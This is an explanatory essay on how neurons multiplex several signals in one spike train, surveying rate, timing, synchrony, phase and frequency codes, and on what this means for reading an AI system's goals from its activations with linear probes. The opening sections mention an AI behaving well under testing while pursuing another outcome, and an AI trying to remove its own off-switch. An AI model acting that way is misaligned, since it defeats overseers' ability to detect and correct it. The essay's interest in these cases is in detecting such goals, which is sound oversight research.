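# Multiplexed Coding in Brains and the Reading of Goals from AI Activations

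## What it means to read a variable, or a target, from activity

Multiplexing means sending two or more separately recoverable signals through one channel, as telephone engineers do when they put many calls on one cable. In the brain, the channel is a single nerve cell or a group of them. One cell's activity may depend on both what an animal sees and what it is about to do, and a researcher recording from that cell has to separate the two. People who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, have a similar task because single units in these networks also respond to several unrelated things.

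Some of those researchers are trying to identify the outcome that an AI system is acting to bring about. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to this, because a system might behave well under testing while pursuing an outcome that requires good behaviour only temporarily. An overseer who could read the outcome from the system's internal activity could step in before it happened. Neuroscientists have spent decades reading variables from cells that carry more than one, so their methods may help.

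### Spikes and firing rates

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through its dendrites, which are branching extensions of the cell, and sends its own signal along a fibre called the axon. That signal is a spike (or action potential), a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues point out in the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* that a given neuron's spikes all look alike and keep their form as they travel down the axon. The shape therefore cannot carry a message, but the number and timing of the spikes can vary. The sequence of spikes from one neuron is its spike train, which most analyses treat as a list of times.

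A single incoming spike usually shifts the receiving cell's voltage by about one millivolt, and the cell fires only when its voltage is 20 to 30 millivolts above its resting level. By the textbook's estimate, about 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short window to trigger one new spike. Each spike therefore reflects many inputs, and those inputs need not concern the same variable.

The firing rate is the number of spikes in a time window divided by the length of the window. Twelve spikes in 400 milliseconds make a rate of 30 spikes per second. The average can also be taken over cells instead of time. *What's different with spiking neurons?* defines population activity as the total number of spikes the neurons emit in a short interval, divided by the number of neurons and the length of the interval. In the areas of monkey cortex compared in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*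 (deCharms and Zador, 2000), neurons spent most of their time firing at tens of spikes per second or below. At such rates, the choice of window matters a lot. A neuron firing at 30 spikes per second produces on average 0.3 spikes in ten milliseconds, so most windows of that length are empty, and the spike count becomes a record of when single spikes occurred.

### Units, layers and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector,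 the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input.

The units that most resemble neurons are in the feed-forward block. A unit multiplies each number in the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of all the units in a layer, at one token, form an activation vector. Researchers also use this term for the state of the residual stream. The activations change with every token, while the weights stay as training set them, whatever text the model receives. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 2,000 activation vectors, one for each token in each layer, and in a large model each vector contains thousands of numbers.

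### Encoding, decoding and mutual information

Researchers can study the relation between a variable and neural activity in two directions. Encoding runs from the variable to the activity. For example, an experimenter shows a monkey bars of light at different angles, counts the spikes that follow each one, and plots the firing rate against the angle to get a tuning curve. Decoding runs from the activity to the variable. A decoder is a rule, usually fitted to data, that estimates the variable, here the angle of the bar, from the spikes. DeCharms and Zador compare decoding with the task of a downstream neuron, which receives only spikes.

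Knowing how a neuron encodes a variable is not always enough to decode that variable from the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron fires most for a vertical bar, at 90 degrees, and its rate falls off equally on both sides. Its tuning curve gives one rate for each angle, but a rate of 20 spikes per second could come from a bar at 60 degrees or one at 120 degrees. A second neuron that fires most at 60 degrees would distinguish the two. Single neurons are usually ambiguous in this way, so decoders generally work on groups of neurons.

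How much does activity reveal about a variable? Mutual information answers this without assuming any particular decoder. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about a variable X that comes from learning the value of another variable Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values x and y, where p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. If the two variables are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the information is zero.

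Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, give an example with two linked coins whose numbers can also describe a neuron. A light appears on the left or right with equal chance, and the neuron either fires or stays silent. Left and firing occur together with probability 0.4, right and silence also with 0.4, and each of the two mismatches with 0.1. Each match adds 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.27, to the mutual information between the light and the neuron, and each mismatch subtracts about 0.13. The total is 0.28 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Observing the neuron therefore reduces uncertainty about the side of the light from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The neuron allows a correct guess four times out of five, but a guess without it is already right half the time.

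Mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships, which an ordinary correlation can miss. But it requires the variable to vary. If the light always appears on the left, there is no uncertainty about its position to reduce, so the mutual information is zero however much the neuron fires. This becomes a serious problem when the variable is a target that an agent never changes.

### The linear probe

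For artificial networks the simplest decoder in wide use is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the estimate. Suppose a layer has three units with activations 2, 0.5 and −1, and the probe for "this text is in French" has weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1 with a constant of −1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.3, which is above zero, so the probe classifies the text as French. With more than two categories, the probe computes one sum for each category and converts the sums into probabilities.

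The probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples. A researcher runs many texts through the network, keeping the network's own weights frozen, and records an activation vector for each text (often the one at the last token) along with the true answer. A fitting procedure then finds the probe weights that best reproduce the answers, and the researcher tests them on texts not used in the fitting. This method requires someone to know the true answers in advance, which is easy when the probe is meant to identify a text's language.

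A linear probe's accuracy measures usable information, the part that a weighted sum of the activations can extract. This is different from mutual information, although *High-level interpretability*, a 2023 research agenda on detecting the objectives of AI systems, at first treated probe accuracy as a measurement of it and added a correction after a reader objected. No processing step can add information about something in the input, so the raw input always contains at least as much of it as any later layer. (DeCharms and Zador make the same point about the senses, where the most faithful copy of a stimulus is at the sensory surface.) Yet a linear probe may fail on the raw pixels of an image and succeed on a layer halfway through the network. A probe's success also doesn't show that the network itself uses the information. DeCharms and Zador give the example of a neuron with no axon, whose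 spikes an experimenter can decode even though they don't affect the animal's behaviour.

### Why an agent must contain target information

Here, an agent is a system that takes in observations and selects actions. Its target is the outcome it selects those actions to bring about. A chess program and a thermostat both fit this definition, whether or not either has a mind.

The AI safety researcher Paul Colognese argues that any agent that reliably reaches the same outcome from many starting points must contain information about that outcome, its target. At each step, some of the available actions lead to the outcome and others do not, and the agent takes ones that do. It must select them by some criterion that separates the two groups, and a criterion unrelated to the outcome could not do so. Target information is whatever inside the agent provides this criterion. Because the agent uses this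 information to choose the actions that produce the outcome, the information exists before the outcome does, and an overseer with access to the agent's internals could in principle find it in time.

The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, partly because it uses "information" in a weak sense. An agent that turns right at every junction will always reach the exit in a set of mazes where the exit happens to lie that way. Its rule separates good moves from bad ones, but no part of the agent represents the exit. The argument guarantees that the agent contains some information of this weak kind, but not that the information is compact, sits in one place, or would mean anything to a person who found it. *High-level interpretability* describes the properties it can derive for objectives as "rather weak", since they do not distinguish an objective from other things the agent uses to choose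 actions, such as its knowledge of its surroundings.

### A constant, a variable and an evaluation function

Small examples show how differently target information can be stored. Take a thermostat that can turn on either a radiator or an air conditioner, and build it as a tiny neural network. Its input is the room temperature T, and its target temperature is T*. Two hidden units compute

h₁ = ReLU(T* − T) and h₂ = ReLU(T − T*)

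and the radiator comes on if h₁ is at least as large as h₂. Otherwise the air conditioner does. With a target of 20 degrees and a room at 17, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the radiator comes on. At 22 degrees h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, and the air conditioner takes over.

In this thermostat the target is a constant in the weights, specifically in the biases, the fixed numbers that units add to their weighted sums. It need not appear as the number 20. If we multiply the input weights and biases of both hidden units by 5 and divide their output weights by 5, the thermostat behaves exactly as before, but its biases are now 100 and −100. Dividing each bias by the same unit's input weight and reversing the sign still gives 20. Someone who knows how the network computes can therefore work out the target from the relation between the biases and the input weights.

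Reading the target is harder with a fitted decoder. If we record this one thermostat's activations for a year, the target is 20 in every record. A probe can then score perfectly by always outputting 20 without using the activations, for the same reason that the neuron gave no information about a light that never moved. To learn to read the target, the probe would need records from many thermostats with different settings, or from one whose setting changes.

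That second case is a thermostat with a dial, where the target is a variable that the agent receives or computes while it runs. *High-level interpretability* uses the example of an agent that has to reach a piece of cheese in a maze it has not met before. The cheese's position differs from maze to maze, so the weights cannot contain it. The agent has to extract the position from the image and hold it somewhere in its activations. The paper also gives the more worrying example of an AI system trying to remove its own off-switch. Such a system would need current information about where the switch is and how people guard it. *High-level interpretability* predicts that this run-time information will be easier to detect than fixed information, and its experiments with probes on maze-solving agents start from that prediction. However, the cheese's position would show an overseer where the agent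 is heading in that maze, but the agent's tendency to head for cheese and ignore a gem may still be encoded in its weights.

Planning agents store the target in yet another way. Such an agent has no ready-made rule for its situation. It takes each available plan in turn, uses an internal model of the world to work out where the plan would lead, gives that imagined outcome a score and carries out the plan with the highest score. The target information is in the function that assigns the scores. For an agent that moves a mouse through a maze towards a yellow star, the function might be

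V = −( |x_mouse − x_star| + |y_mouse − y_star| )

which is zero when the mouse is on the star and falls by one for every square of distance, ignoring walls. Put the star at (5, 5) and a red gem at (2, 5). A plan that ends on the gem scores −3, one that ends at (5, 4) scores −1, and one that ends on the star scores 0 and wins.

No single weight or activation in this agent is the target. An overseer who had located the evaluation function could feed it imagined states of the maze and find that "mouse on star" scored highest. Replacing the star's coordinates with the gem's in the function's input would send the mouse to the gem without changing the agent's model of the maze. But it is hard to locate the function inside a large network and recognise that its output is a score. The activations also represent many outcomes that the agent will never pursue. While the agent considers the plan that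 ends on the gem, some of its units represent the mouse on the gem, and a probe could detect that state with perfect accuracy.

### Representing an outcome and having it as a goal

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates a proposition, such as "the mouse is on the gem", from a system's attitude towards it. The system may believe the proposition, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal, and these attitudes lead to very different behaviour. An AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a different state from one that has a war as its goal, though the concept of war may be active in both. The proposition can also be unclear from the active concepts alone. If a researcher finds "kill" and "humans" active together, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

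Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositional ones, which persist while inactive. For example, a person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. The fixed thermostat's 20 degrees is closer to a dispositional attitude, and the position of the cheese during a run is closer to an active one. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal, as long as nobody takes this to mean that it has a mind.

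In this vocabulary, probes are mostly tools for finding beliefs. Researchers train a probe on cases in which they know whether a proposition is true. Chalmers cites work in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and then used probes to tell from its activity which squares held black or white pieces. They could check the answers against the actual board. Researchers have no comparable check for a goal, because the outcome has not happened yet and the system's aim is what they are trying to find out. Chalmers concludes that probing does not obviously extend to goals unless independent information about them is available.

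Theories of what makes an internal state represent something appeal to two kinds of fact: the information the state carries about the world, and how the system uses it. Even with enough labels, a probe by itself detects only the information. On a standard account that Chalmers reports, a system has an outcome as its goal roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true, so identifying a goal also requires knowing how the system uses the state. A planner's target, its model of the maze and the outcomes it has imagined and rejected may all concern the same squares, but the target plays a different part in the choice of action.

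Another difficulty is that a single unit can mix several signals, as the first hidden unit of the thermostat with a dial mixes the temperature and the target. When its activation is 3, the room may be at 17 degrees with the dial at 20, or at 15 with the dial at 18, and we can't tell which from that activation alone. The other hidden unit and the thermometer reading resolve the ambiguity, because T + h₁ − h₂ equals T* at every temperature. That is a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe could learn it from records in which the dial had moved. The thermostat has only three numbers to combine, and its wiring is easy to follow. A language model has thousands in each layer, and a single one of its neurons, as Zhang and colleagues note, may be active for several unrelated concepts. If one unit carries the target along with other variables, how could anyone separate the target from the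 rest?

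## Rate, timing and synchrony: several signals in one spike train

Two spike trains may contain the same number of spikes at different times, or different numbers of spikes at the same spacing. If one variable changes the number and another changes the spacing, a researcher can recover both variables from a single neuron by measuring each property separately. Neuroscientists have described several such arrangements, some with good experimental support and others that exist mainly in simulations.

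### What counts as multiplexing

In a rate code, the number of spikes in a time window carries the information. In a temporal code, the timing of spikes carries information that their number does not. Timing must add information beyond the number because a neuron that fires more often also has shorter gaps between its spikes, so gaps that change with the stimulus may only reflect a change in rate.

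In practice, the length of the time window separates rate from timing. *Perceptual uncertainty*, which discusses touch in rats and monkeys, treats the rate as a spike count over a window, usually around 100 milliseconds, that is at least a few times longer than the average gap between spikes. A temporal pattern is the sequence of spikes in bins of 5 to 10 milliseconds or less.

Lankarany and Prescott (2015), in *Multiplexed coding through synchronous and asynchronous spiking*, describe the signals in multiplexing as simultaneous yet independent. Engineers also use the word for channels that carry signals in turn. Independence is the harder requirement to meet. Suppose a neuron in the visual system fires more for brighter spots of light and also for larger ones. A small bright spot and a large dim one could then both produce twenty spikes. If the two responses differ in no other way, no decoder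 can tell them apart, so the neuron is not multiplexing brightness and size, even though it responds to both.

For multiplexing, there must be two readouts of the same activity. If r is the activity and A and B are the variables, we need functions f and g such that

f(r) ≈ A, whatever the value of B, and g(r) ≈ B, whatever the value of A.

To test this, an experimenter has to vary A and B separately. If bright spots were always large, for example, a single readout would appear to recover both variables.

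### A neuron that skips cycles

Imagine a neuron that responds to a vibrating probe on a fingertip. It fires only at the peak of the vibration, at most once per cycle, and it skips most cycles. A vibration of 200 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) has a cycle of 5 milliseconds, so the gaps between spikes are always multiples of 5. At 300 Hz they are multiples of 3.33. The amplitude of the vibration determines how many cycles the neuron skips:

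| Vibration | Spikes in 250 ms | First four gaps (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 200 Hz | 5 | 35, 60, 45, 70 |
| Weak, 300 Hz | 5 | 36.7, 60, 43.3, 70 |
| Strong, 200 Hz | 20 | 5, 15, 10, 20 |
| Strong, 300 Hz | 20 | 6.7, 13.3, 10, 20 |

The spike count gives the amplitude at either frequency, and we use the gaps between spikes to find the frequency. A gap of 35 milliseconds is seven cycles at 200 Hz but ten and a half at 300 Hz, so it rules out 300 Hz. The gaps of 60 and 70 milliseconds fit both frequencies, as does every multiple of 10 milliseconds, because 10 milliseconds is exactly two cycles at 200 Hz and three at 300 Hz.

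These ambiguous gaps do little harm as long as some of the other gaps are unambiguous. In the weak 200 Hz case, the neuron fires on one cycle in ten. If it skips cycles at random, about 47 per cent of its gaps will be multiples of 10 milliseconds, and all four gaps will be ambiguous about one time in 20. In the strong case there are 19 gaps, so they are almost never all ambiguous. A stronger vibration therefore makes the frequency easier to identify, but doesn't change which frequency the gaps indicate.

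The gaps of 35 and 36.7 milliseconds differ by only 1.7 milliseconds. If the neuron's timing varied by more than that, the gaps would be hard to tell apart and the frequency would be hard to recover, but the spike count would stay the same. Researchers can therefore test which variables depend on precise timing by shifting the recorded spikes by small random amounts and checking which variables their decoders can no longer recover.

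### Vibrations in the touch cortex of monkeys

Harvey, Saal and colleagues (2013), in *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, found real neurons that work somewhat like this. They vibrated a steel probe against the fingertips of two awake macaques and recorded from 211 neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. From the earliest stage of processing to the latest, 69 neurons were in area 3b, 103 in area 1 and 39 in area 2. Meanwhile the monkeys compared the brightness of dots on a screen, a task meant only to keep them alert. Some vibrations were simple sine waves at seven frequencies from 50 to 800 Hz, each at ten amplitudes. Others were sums of two sine waves or bands of noise, which are closer to what a finger feels as it moves across a surface.

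Firing rates rose with the logarithm of the vibration's amplitude and hardly depended on its frequency. For each neuron, Harvey and colleagues compared a model with one relation between amplitude and rate to a model with a separate relation for each frequency. The second model predicted the rates significantly better in only 3 per cent of neurons, and even this advantage disappeared when they excluded frequencies below 100 Hz. Above 100 Hz, therefore, a spike count reflects a vibration's amplitude regardless of its frequency.

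Spike timing reflected the vibration's frequency. In area 3b, 86 per cent of neurons fired preferentially during one part of the vibration's cycle, a pattern called phase locking. The share was 43 per cent in area 1 and 3 per cent in area 2. Most of these neurons followed only the slower vibrations, but 16 stayed locked above 200 Hz, some of them up to 800 Hz, where a cycle lasts 1.25 milliseconds. The phase-locked neurons were much less precise than the imaginary neuron. On a scale where 0 means spikes fall evenly over the cycle and 1 means they all fall at the same point, they averaged 0.35 at 50 Hz and 0.18 at 800 Hz.

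To test for multiplexing directly, Harvey and colleagues reduced each one-second response to its spike count and the frequency at which the spectrum of the spike train peaked. The spectrum measures how strongly the spike train repeats at each frequency. They sorted each of the two values into seven bins and calculated how much mutual information it shared with the amplitude and with the frequency of the vibration. They left out vibrations at 50 and 800 Hz because the amplitudes used there did not overlap, so a neuron that responded only to amplitude would have seemed to carry information about frequency.

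The spike counts were informative about amplitude, but the spectral peaks carried almost no information about it. The reverse was true for frequency, most clearly between 200 and 400 Hz. The firing rates of the phase-locked neurons also carried more information about amplitude than those of the other neurons in areas 3b and 1, so the two signals were not divided between two sets of cells. These results come close to meeting the definition of multiplexing.

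Harvey and colleagues used human judgements to investigate whether the brain uses spike timing. Eight people felt pairs of noise vibrations and rated how different they were. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from how differently the monkeys' phase-locked neurons had responded to the same pairs. Differences in firing rate accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the ratings (an R² of 0.41), while differences in the histograms of gaps between spikes accounted for 67 per cent.

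A histogram of gaps also reflects the rate, so this comparison shows that timing improves on the rate's predictions, not that timing alone predicts better. As a control, the researchers made artificial spike trains with the same slow changes in rate but random fine timing, and predictions from these were only as good as those from the rates. Differences in the vibrations' amplitude and frequency together accounted for 74 per cent, so the gap histograms captured most of what there was to predict.

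The evidence that timing shapes perception is still indirect, because the judgements came from people and the spikes from monkeys that were attending to something else. Harvey and colleagues say it would be more conclusive to show that an animal's perception changes from trial to trial with the phase locking of its neurons. Phase locking has also almost disappeared by area 2, so if neurons there represent high frequencies, they must do it in another way.

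Saal, Harvey and Bensmaia (2015), in *Rate and timing of cortical responses driven by separate sensory channels*, traced the sources of the two signals by modelling the responses of cortical neurons from simulated input. They found that one population of nerve fibres, called rapidly adapting fibres, drives the strength of the response while another shapes its timing. The signals thus seem to travel from the skin in partly separate fibres and share a spike train only in the cortex. Long, Lieber and Bensmaia (2022), in *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex*, moved everyday textures across the fingertips of macaques and found that these, like vibration, produce precisely timed spikes in the cortex.

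### Sorting the spikes before reading them

In the touch neurons, each spike adds to the count and also helps mark the frequency. Other codes assign different spikes to different signals, so the decoder has to sort the spikes first.

Synchrony-division multiplexing is one such code. When an object touches the skin, the pressure varies gradually across most of its surface and abruptly at its edges. An abrupt change makes many neurons fire within a few milliseconds of one another. Gradual changes alter how often each neuron fires, but the neurons fire at different times. *Synchrony-Division Neural Multiplexing* (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2023) starts from recordings in the touch cortex of rats, where synchronous spikes represented sudden changes in stimulus intensity and asynchronous spikes represented the intensity itself.

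Rezaei and colleagues then simulated 30 identical neurons that all received the same mixture of a slow and a fast signal, each with its own added noise. A standard measure of what a neuron responds to is the spike-triggered average, which is the average stimulus just before a spike. When they averaged over all the spikes, they recovered the slow signal but missed the fast one, because synchronous spikes are rare and had little effect on the average. Averaging the synchronous and asynchronous spikes separately recovered both signals.

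This sorting requires recordings from several neurons, because a spike is synchronous only in relation to other neurons' spikes, so the channel is the whole group. Synchrony does not guarantee a second signal. Grewe, Kruscha and colleagues (2017) compared two types of sensory nerve fibre in weakly electric fish and reached the conclusion in their title, *Synchronous spikes are necessary but not sufficient for a synchrony code*. The part of the zebrafish brain that first processes smells is a clearer positive case. According to *Multiplexing using synchrony in the zebrafish olfactory bulb*, firing rates there carry information about which odour is present, but the activity becomes more informative about the odour's category as the analysis gives more weight to spikes locked to a shared oscillation.

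In the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, different signals can be sorted using the spikes of a single neuron. Hong, Negrello and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplexed coding by cerebellar Purkinje neurons*, studied 34 Purkinje cells, whose axons are the only output of the cerebellar cortex, while monkeys made rapid eye movements. These cells fire fast and regularly, with occasional pauses. The spikes just before a pause tended to mark the moment when the eye began to move, while the rate of the regular spikes tracked the course of the movement. A linear prediction from eye velocity accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in that rate, against 35 per cent for spikes at the edges of pauses. The separation is imperfect, since the spikes at the edges of pauses also partly tracked eye velocity.

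### Timing relative to a rhythm

A temporal code needs a time reference. For the touch neurons, it was the vibration itself. In a phase-of-firing code, it is a rhythm in the brain. Researchers usually measure this rhythm as the local field potential, the slow fluctuation in voltage around an electrode that reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells. Cattani, Einevoll and Panzeri (2015), in *Phase-of-Firing Code*, give the example of two stimuli that produce the same number of spikes, but at different points in the rhythm's cycle. A decoder can tell these stimuli apart if it follows the rhythm as well as counting spikes, but not from the count alone.

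The best-known case is the place cells of the rat hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one small region of its surroundings. In 1993 John O'Keefe and Michael Recce found that as a rat runs through this region, the cell fires progressively earlier in each cycle of a 7 to 12 Hz rhythm. This alone did not establish a second signal, because stronger input could make a cell fire both more often and earlier in the cycle. The phase would then only repeat the information in the rate. But Cattani and colleagues report that a later study, which decoded groups of place cells, found information in the phase that was missing from the rates. Spikes on the falling part of the wave gave the best estimate of the rat's position, while spikes on the rising part carried the direction it was heading.

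Panzeri and other colleagues had earlier shown a colour film to anaesthetised macaques and recorded from their primary visual cortex. Different scenes often produced similar firing rates, but the spikes came at different phases of slow rhythms. Rate and phase together gave more than 50 per cent more information about which scene was playing than rate alone. Cattani and colleagues describe three largely complementary signals in the auditory cortex of awake macaques: the firing rate, patterns of spikes accurate to a millisecond, and the phase of a slow rhythm. They add that, as of 2015, nobody had shown that phase and rate both contribute to an animal's decisions.

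Phase may also separate variables more closely related to goals. *Phase of firing coding of learning variables across the fronto-striatal network* reports that neurons encoded a choice's outcome, the difference between that outcome and the expected one, and the history of earlier outcomes at different phases of a single rhythm.

### Frequency-division multiplexing and the two meanings of "frequency"

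In the vibration experiment, amplitude and frequency described the probe's movement on the skin. The neural signals were the number of spikes and the pattern of their timing, which changed with the stimulus. For both 200 Hz and 300 Hz vibrations, the spectrum of the spike train peaked at the vibration frequency.

Frequency-division multiplexing instead gives each signal its own band of frequencies, and the signal changes the strength or phase of the oscillation within that band. An AM radio station, for example, might broadcast at 900 kilohertz and vary the strength of the wave to carry speech. Another station can broadcast at 1,000 kilohertz at the same time, and a listener separates the two by tuning the radio. *The contribution of frequency-specific activity to hierarchical information processing* points out that hearing researchers increasingly use "multiplexing" for parallel processing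 at several timescales, which is not what telecommunications engineers mean by the term. The touch neurons are an example of this looser usage.

*Oscillations and Filtering Networks Support Flexible Routing of Information* (Akam and Kullmann, 2010) showed in a simulation that neurons could use the radio engineer's method. Four networks of 10,000 model neurons each represented an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, such as the tilt of a line, and all four sent their spikes to one receiving network. When none oscillated, the receiver's input mixed their four patterns, and an estimate of one network's angle from this input had a standard deviation of 39 degrees, little better than a guess.

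Akam and Kullmann then made one network oscillate at about 41 Hz while keeping its average firing rate almost unchanged. They grouped the incoming spikes by the sending neurons' preferred angle and measured how strongly each group's activity fluctuated at 41 Hz. Only the oscillating network contributed much at that frequency, so the pattern of fluctuations across the groups reproduced its signal, and the standard deviation fell to 3.5 degrees. A simulated network with inhibitory neurons that resonated near this frequency could filter the input itself, with a standard deviation of 4.3 degrees. If several networks oscillate in different bands, a filter for each band can extract each signal. The individual neurons fired irregularly, about five times a second, and the rhythm appeared only when Akam and Kullmann pooled hundreds of them.

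In their later model, described in Akam and Kullmann (2012), *Efficient “Communication through Coherence” Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, this works only if the oscillation is strong and the wanted signal differs from the others in the frequency, phase or strength of its oscillation. Inputs that oscillate independently in the same band interfere badly with one another. A review, Akam and Kullmann (2014), *Oscillatory multiplexing of population codes for selective communication in the mammalian brain*, proposes that brains use this mechanism to change which areas communicate without changing the wiring.

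The evidence from real brains is much weaker than the evidence for the rate and timing codes in touch. A direct demonstration would require two variables that an experimenter can change separately, each carried in its own band by the same population, and a receiving area that follows one of them and ignores the other. Existing results cover parts of this:

- *Encoding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Local Field Potential Spectra* cites recordings in which slow and fast rhythms in the visual cortex acted as independent channels during films. It also cautions that field potentials mostly reflect the input to cells, so other neurons may be unable to use all the information in them.
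- *The contribution of frequency-specific activity to hierarchical information processing* found that in human auditory cortex, lower frequencies dominated signals from higher areas to lower ones, and higher frequencies dominated the opposite direction.
- Salvan, Lazari and colleagues, in *Causal evidence of network communication in whole-brain dynamics*, used light to make neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mice (an area that sends signals to the hippocampus) fire at different frequencies, and found that the effects across the brain differed in location. This is causal evidence that the frequency matters, but the experimenters imposed the rhythm, and it carried no message of the animal's own.

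Cariani and Baker (2022), in *Time Is of the Essence*, leave open whether rhythms cause communication or are a by-product of it. They note that stimuli that disrupt or reset brain rhythms usually do not change basic perceptions dramatically. In insects, a drug that abolishes oscillations in the olfactory system impairs discrimination of similar odours but not coarser discriminations. This suggests that the rhythm helps with some tasks without being the main carrier of the signal.

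### How much does timing add?

Rolls and Treves (2011) argue in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain* that firing rates carry most of the information in the cortex and that timing adds little. Much of their evidence comes from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing whose neurons respond to faces and objects. When monkeys looked at still pictures, a full temporal description of the spike trains gave perhaps 10 per cent more information than the rate in a well-chosen window. Most of this extra information came from the delay before the response began. A brain can use that delay only if it has another way to know when the picture appeared, which Rolls and Treves consider unlikely in natural vision. Firing rates can also convey information quickly, since the spike count in 20 milliseconds contained 30 per cent of the information available over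 400 milliseconds.

They also explain why some early experiments had suggested the opposite. One group had found nearly three times as much information in a temporal code as in the rate, but this was an artefact of too little data. Suppose an experimenter shows two pictures 20 times each and records whether a spike occurred in each of 320 one-millisecond bins. Almost every response will be unique and will therefore have occurred with only one of the pictures. A naive calculation will then give about one bit of information, even if the neuron's response doesn't depend on the picture. A spike count has far fewer possible values, so most of them will occur with both pictures and the error will be much smaller.

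This is a strong argument about still pictures, but Rolls and Treves accept that spike timing can code stimuli that change over time. Their fast rate code can follow a film, but it would fail for the vibrations because a 20-millisecond window contains four cycles at 200 Hz and six at 300 Hz, and a neuron that skips most cycles may well fire once in either case. The sampling problem does not account for the touch results. Harvey and colleagues used the same number of bins for rate and timing, and applied a correction for limited data that Treves had helped to develop. The correction was less than 10 per cent of the reported effects.

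Rolls and Treves also object that information in the phase of firing may never reach the rest of the brain in a usable form. The work that Cattani and colleagues reviewed had not yet answered this objection for phase, but there is a partial answer for temporal patterns in touch. *Perceptual uncertainty* reports that when rats feel a texture with their whiskers, both the number of spikes and their pattern contribute to the rat's judgement on each trial. In *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, Cariani and Baker (2025) cite experiments in which electrical stimulation with suitable temporal patterns produced sensations of vibration, pitch, colour, taste and pain. They find candidate temporal codes in nearly every sense, but call a code "established" only if there is causal evidence for it.

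The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because rates may be enough to identify a still face, while timing seems necessary for a vibration at 300 Hz. An animal's goal usually lasts for seconds or longer, so it is more like the still face. That would make firing rates the natural place to look for it first, although the results on learning and phase are a reason to look beyond rates as well.

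### What each decoder needs

All these codes can coexist in the same recording, but each needs a different decoder, and some decoders need more than one neuron's spikes.

| Code | What the decoder measures | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Number of spikes in a window | The start and length of the window |
| Spacing of spikes | Histogram of gaps, or the spectrum of the train | Spike times accurate to about a millisecond |
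| Delay of the response | Time from stimulus to first spike | The time at which the stimulus began |
| Synchrony-division | Timing of synchronous spikes and rate of the others | Simultaneous recordings from several neurons |
| Pauses and regular firing | Timing of spikes beside pauses and rate of regular spikes | A long enough record to identify the pauses |
| Phase of firing | Position of each spike in a cycle | A recording of the reference rhythm |
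| Frequency-division | Strength or phase of oscillation in each band | Many neurons, and the right bands |

The choice of decoder can change which neurons appear to carry information about a sound. Drotos, Wajdi and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons in the inferior colliculus use multiplexing to encode features*, played rising and falling tones to mice and recorded from 46 neurons in a midbrain centre for hearing. In a standard comparison of spike counts, only nine neurons distinguished the two directions. A decoder that received the spikes in 2.3-millisecond bins could identify the direction from 25 neurons, 20 of which had appeared unselective in the spike-count comparison. When the researchers shuffled the order of the bins, the number fell to two.

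An experimenter who had only counted spikes would have concluded that most of these neurons carried no information about direction. A linear probe may likewise fail on a language model only because a weighted sum is the wrong readout. Successful decoding needs checking too. Drotos and colleagues could decode several features of the tones from single neurons, but the accuracy for direction sometimes depended on how fast the tone rose or fell. For those neurons, one readout may not recover the direction at every speed.

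## Neurons that switch between signals over time

The touch neurons carried amplitude and frequency in the same stretch of activity. A channel can also carry signals one at a time. In time-division multiplexing, telephone engineers who have more signals than wires use a switch that connects each signal in turn to a shared wire for a short time. Groh, Schmehl and colleagues (2024), in *Signal switching may enhance processing power of the brain*, propose that neurons do something similar when an animal sees or hears several things at once.

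### Two stimuli, one set of neurons

Most sensory neurons respond to a wide range of stimuli. As Jun, Ruff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex*, neighbouring letters on a page are probably less than a quarter of a degree apart, but a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1) responds to anything in a patch at least half a degree wide, even at the centre of gaze. Neighbouring letters therefore drive many of the same neurons. A decoder can still locate a single stimulus from the peak of activity across the population, but when there are two stimuli, their peaks may merge.

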